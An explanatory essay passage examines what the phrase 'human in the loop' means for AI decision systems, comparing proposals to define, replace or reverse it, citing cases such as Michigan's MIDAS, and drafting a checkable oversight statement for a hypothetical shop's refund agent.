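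A person with authority over individual cases may still be unable to stop a system from repeating an error. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, a 2026 opinion piece about US federal agencies, warns that a reviewer can technically satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement yet lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. It argues that somebody must have the power to suspend the whole system and accept responsibility when it fails. A benefits official who notices the same mistake in 40 files can correct all 40, but the mistake will keep appearing in new files if she can't get the software switched off. The stop button in Article 14 addresses this if the person assigned to it is allowed to use it.

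European officials are still working out what effective oversight involves in practice. In 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor published guidance on human oversight of automated decisions, which Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop* pointed out to compliance officers. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers companies a non-binding guide to the AI Act's oversight rules, meant for use until common European standards are ready. One of the draft standards, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists as prEN 18229-3, is supposed to supply terminology and requirements for human oversight.

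## Whether to keep, qualify or drop the phrase

If the online shop put "a human is in the loop" on its returns page, the sentence would be true because the manager approves large refunds. In the broad sense, it would still be true if she left and the only people involved were those who had labelled the shop's training data. Several writers have noticed this problem but disagree about how to fix it. Some would restrict the phrase to one meaning. Others would describe the person's job instead, reverse the phrase or replace it with a scale.

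### Keeping it for systems that learn

Wilson and colleagues want people to stop using the phrase for deployed decision systems. They call its loose use "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", in which a company makes a product sound better for the environment than it is. An insurer would be humanwashing if it advertised a human in the loop and meant a clerk who confirms refusals without reading them. A separate word for the practice is useful because the advertisement needn't contain a false statement.

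They object that these systems lack a robot's return path, which they illustrate with part of a 1978 drawing by Sheridan, Verplank and Brooks. The drawing comes from work on undersea vehicles and shows the operator literally in the loop. They accept the phrase only for interactive learning.

This argument is weaker for agents. When the refund agent issues a payment, the software returns a message that the money has been sent or that the customer's card has expired, and the agent reads it before its next step. If the manager rejects a refund, the agent receives her answer in the same way. She is therefore part of a loop, much like the operator in the drawing.

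But the report "Paid" confirms only that the money moved, not that the customer was owed it. If the photograph of the broken coffee machine came from another complaint, nothing in the agent's next input will reveal the fraud. A coding agent gets better information, because a failed test is some evidence that its edit was wrong. The refund agent gets no such evidence about its decision to pay, so the objection still has some force.

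The proposal could also make the phrase more misleading. If everyone followed it, the insurer couldn't use "human in the loop" for the handler who must approve each refusal, but could still use it for the clerks who labelled old claims. Customers would then see the phrase only in the sense furthest from what they expect. Wilson and colleagues surely don't want that, since they stress that nobody designed learning loops to provide oversight.

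Their rule is also hard to apply when one correction serves both purposes. They describe interactive learning systems as far from ready for consequential uses, yet Amazon's review service for documents such as insurance claims already supports both purposes.

Their practical advice applies whether or not a system has a loop. For any decision system, they would ask what effect the person has and whether any work provides evidence of it. If no effect is evident, they consider the claim of a human in the loop to be probably humanwashing. This may be unfair to a company whose new system has a conscientious reviewer but no track record, though the company can collect the evidence much more easily than its customers can.

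### Keeping it with a definition

Baum and Laux also dislike the metaphor, which they think "obscures more than it reveals", but they keep the labels. Their test is whether the process can produce a decision without the person. This doesn't require a return path, so it works equally well for an agent and for a single refusal letter.

Other writers define the phrase differently. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the person as someone involved in one particular decision made together with an algorithm. Their definition includes people who can intervene but don't have to, and people whose intervention doesn't help. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, require the person to have some meaningful influence over particular cases. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes people "actively integrated into the AI's operational cycle",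 which could cover almost anyone who works with the system while it runs.

The first three definitions classify the shop's staff as follows:

| Person | Necessary for every decision (Baum and Laux's test) | Involved in a particular decision (the law professors' test) | Meaningful influence over particular cases (the test in *Strange Loops*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who approves every large refund without reading it | In the loop | In the loop | Not in the loop |
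| Supervisor who can cancel small refunds and sometimes does | On the loop | In the loop | In the loop |
| Clerk who labelled past complaints | Not in the loop | Not in the loop | Not in the loop |

The definitions agree only about the clerk, the only person a machine-learning researcher would say is in the loop. Other writers have added new labels instead of definitions. Anderson and Fort, for example, describe humans above, over, under and outside the loop.

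A definition works well in a contract or technical standard, where readers can look it up. It is little help to a customer who sees six words on a returns page and has no reason to think they have a special meaning.

Even someone in a clearly defined position may be unable to do the job. In Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen complain that policymakers took up "on the loop" to move people further from the systems they were supposed to control. They contrast this with Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty with the Soviet air defence forces in 1983 when a computer warned of a nuclear attack, and correctly judged it a false alarm. Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, whereas many automated systems now act in milliseconds. Baum and Laux could fairly reply that they define a person's position, not the person's chances of success,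 but a customer would want to know about both.

### Naming the person's job

Crootof and colleagues call their own definition misleading and object that it hides everyone else who affects a decision, but they adopted it because lawmakers tend to think in those terms. In their example of a lift, every passenger is a human in the loop if the loop includes choosing the floor, but not if it consists only of moving the lift between floors, which has had no human in it since lift operators disappeared. A law that required a human in the loop of a lift would have no clear meaning until someone specified the loop.

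They would have lawmakers state what the person is there to do, and they list nine possible roles. The examples from the shop are invented:

| Role | Purpose | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias | Notice a photograph from another complaint |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Switch off an agent that pays everyone twice |
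| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Explain a refusal |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | Listen to an upset customer |
| Accountability | Take responsibility | Answer to the owner for a bad payment |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | Sign a compliance form |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Keep a thousand refunds from going out in a minute |
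| "Warm body" | Preserve a job | Stay employed after the agent arrives |
| Interface | Help people to use the system | Type in complaints from customers who phone |

How much power the person needs depends on their role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives genuine reasons for a decision must understand how the system reached it, but needn't be able to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs no power. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for this last role. An employer could describe all three people as "in the loop".

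A case from Michigan shows why describing a person's role is not enough without evidence of how well they perform it. The state used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, at first without human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93 percent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers may have handled different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what they contributed. But even if they prevented many false accusations, an accused person who was told "a human reviewed your case" still had nearly an even chance of being wrongly accused.

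A law can safely use the phrase if it also explains what it requires. Crootof and colleagues describe US railway rules for automatic train control under which designers must keep the operator "in the loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time. The rules also require designers to allow for people's imperfect memory and limited capacity to process information. With these details, a designer who had never heard the phrase could work out much of what to build.

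Organisations may not name the role honestly. Crootof and colleagues suspect that few designers would admit to employing a liability sponge, and note that professionals often defend their jobs by claiming to correct errors. They suggest less regulatory scrutiny for organisations that can justify their description, and fines for those that refuse to give one or get it wrong. Without these incentives, the shop could write "our manager corrects the agent's mistakes" and leave out that she never sees a refund below $200.

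### Putting the AI in the loop

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed reversing the phrase. Wilson and colleagues report that he considered the loop a peripheral place for people and preferred to put computers there, with people at the centre. Natarajan and colleagues' term "AI-in-the-loop" follows the same idea. They observe that a system in which a person decides would exist without the AI, since a physician would treat patients even without software. Baum and Laux apply the same test to the person, asking what would happen if the person were absent.

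The reversal is useful in practice because it changes what engineers measure. When the AI makes the decisions, they usually judge the system by its accuracy. When a physician makes them, Natarajan and colleagues want engineers to ask whether the AI is needed at all and whether patients do better with it. The shop might find that 99 percent of its agent's proposals are correct, but that customers wait longer for large refunds than they did when staff handled everything. Only the waiting times would show whether the agent had improved the shop's service.

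Natarajan and colleagues concede that the two kinds of system are usually nested. Checking whether two drugs interact is a well-defined task that suits automation, but it is part of a diagnosis that a doctor should lead. Refunds are similar, because the AI agent decides whether a complaint seems genuine and the manager decides whether to pay. The AI is in charge of the smaller task and the person of the larger one, so the shop could choose whichever description sounded better.

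Wilson and colleagues add that the reversed phrase still implies a loop and reduces many different arrangements to one. It also implies, without evidence, that a person is in charge. If the insurer renamed its software "AI in the loop", the clerk who has ten seconds for each refusal would have no more control than before.

### Replacing it with a scale

Anderson and Fort think that the phrase and its relatives combine two incompatible ideas, the human as a component that engineers would like to remove and the human as an overseer. They object that these terms measure people by how dispensable they are. For ethical discussion, they propose to rate people's participation in the community that makes a technology. Their IGP scale gives a score from 1 to 3 for each of three qualities:

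- **Inclusion:** 1 if the community thinks anyone could replace the person, 2 if it values their experience, and 3 if it develops the technology around their particular skills and life.
- **Guidance:** 1 if the system merely registers the person's use of it, 2 if developers act on their suggestions, and 3 if they help to design complex parts.
- **Persistence:** 1 for a brief contribution, 2 for one that lasts until the community reaches its goals, and 3 for one that carries over into other projects.

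Anderson and Fort give online workers who label data ratings of 111 to 113, and the developers who employ them a rating of 333. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't distinguish between these groups, even though labellers may affect everything a model does and still have no say in its purpose.

However, the scale doesn't measure authority over an action. Anderson and Fort give 112 or 113 to a person who sits in a self-driving car and can press a button to stop it, about the same score as a labeller gets. A pedestrian in front of the car would care whether that person could stop it, not whether they had helped to write the software.

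The shop's manager might score 212 because she is an experienced employee whose suggestions nobody uses. If the shop took away her power to stop payments but began to act on her suggestions, her score would rise to 222. Anderson and Fort could accept this result, since they set out to measure participation and don't object to engineers' practical use of the older terms. Their scale could usefully accompany a claim about authority but can't replace it.

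### Whether the phrase misleads people

The choice of proposal would matter much less if readers already understood the phrase correctly. Wilson and colleagues write that AI-generated search summaries are full of claims that a human in the loop assures oversight, but give no count. They plan to survey people who work with AI systems about how they interpret their role, how often they override the system and what words they use for it.

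Brennan-Marquez and colleagues offer a way to think about the problem, though not an experiment. They separate whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be:

| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| **No human appears to be** | Faux automation | Full automation |

("Skeuomorphic" describes a design that imitates something older, such as a camera app that makes a shutter noise.) They argue that a mismatch between appearance and reality can deprive people of a meaningful chance to contest decisions, and can prevent the public from deciding whether to automate something at all. They also acknowledge that people may know a human is present but misunderstand what that human does. The table omits this mistake for simplicity, but it is the one that readers of "human in the loop"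 are most likely to make. For example, a customer who got a $60 refund might know that the shop employs a manager and wrongly believe that she approved it.

People in the industry don't agree on the meaning either. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* quotes Dan Leiva, who advises executives on AI and calls "human in the loop" a "meaningless phrase" because companies rarely give the person enough authority. Babak Hodjat, the chief AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, uses it to mean that people must sign off on transactions an agent initiates. Elsewhere in the article, the human in the loop is a call-centre worker who takes over when the agent can't handle a case, which is human fallback. A few interviews can't show how common each meaning is, but they show that the phrase is ambiguous even among people who work with agents.

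In an experiment cited by Crootof and colleagues, Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman found that people regarded a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. It mattered much more whether somebody had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had aggregated it. Although the finding concerns how much the AI did, not how the human's part was described, it suggests that a company has something to gain by mentioning a person, whatever that person does.

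Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would show customers the same description of the shop's agent and randomly assign them to four groups. The first group would see no statement about people, the second would read "a human is in the loop", the third would read that staff had labelled past complaints, and the fourth would read that a manager must approve every refund above $200. All four groups would then say whether a person had to approve a $60 refund, a $480 refund and a refusal, how confident they were in each answer, and whether they would trust each decision.

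With about 400 people in each group, the researchers would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if 40 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other answered wrongly. If people who read the bare phrase were more likely than people who read nothing to be confident that someone had approved the $60 refund, the phrase would be misleading. If most people who read it said they couldn't tell, it would merely be uninformative. The researchers could ask people who write such statements for a living the same questions, to find out whether they expect customers to misunderstand.

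### A claim that someone can check

The shop doesn't need to wait for the experiment. It could replace "a human is in the loop" with this:

> A manager must give approval before our AI agent refunds more than $200 on an order, in money or store credit. She can change the amount or refuse the refund. If she doesn't answer, the agent doesn't pay and the request stays open. The agent makes smaller refunds and turns down requests of any size without a person's approval.

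The shop might have to change its software before it could truthfully publish this. Its original rule could miss split refunds and store credit, and asking whether a human was in the loop wouldn't reveal either gap.

An auditor could check each part:

| Question | The shop's answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | A manager | Match each approval to an employee, in case software is approving refunds |
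| On which actions? | Refunds that take an order above $200 | Add up all the money and credit given for each order |
| Before or after the effect? | Before | Compare the times of approvals and payments |
| With what power? | To approve, change or refuse | Have her refuse a test refund, and confirm that nothing goes out |
| What if she doesn't respond? | The request stays open and unpaid | Leave a test request unanswered |

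These checks wouldn't show that she reads the requests, and the shop doesn't claim that she does. To claim that she catches mistakes, it would need different evidence, such as the number of planted errors she found.

If the manager left and the shop didn't replace her, answering the same questions would give a very different statement: "Our staff labelled past complaints to train the agent. Nobody approves its refunds." A machine-learning researcher could still call this a system with a human in the loop, but the shop would probably hesitate to put the full statement on its returns page.

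If a shop worries that customers won't read a paragraph, it could write "A manager must approve every refund above $200", which is only two words longer than "A human is in the loop". It could link that sentence to the full statement for anyone who wants to know about refusals.
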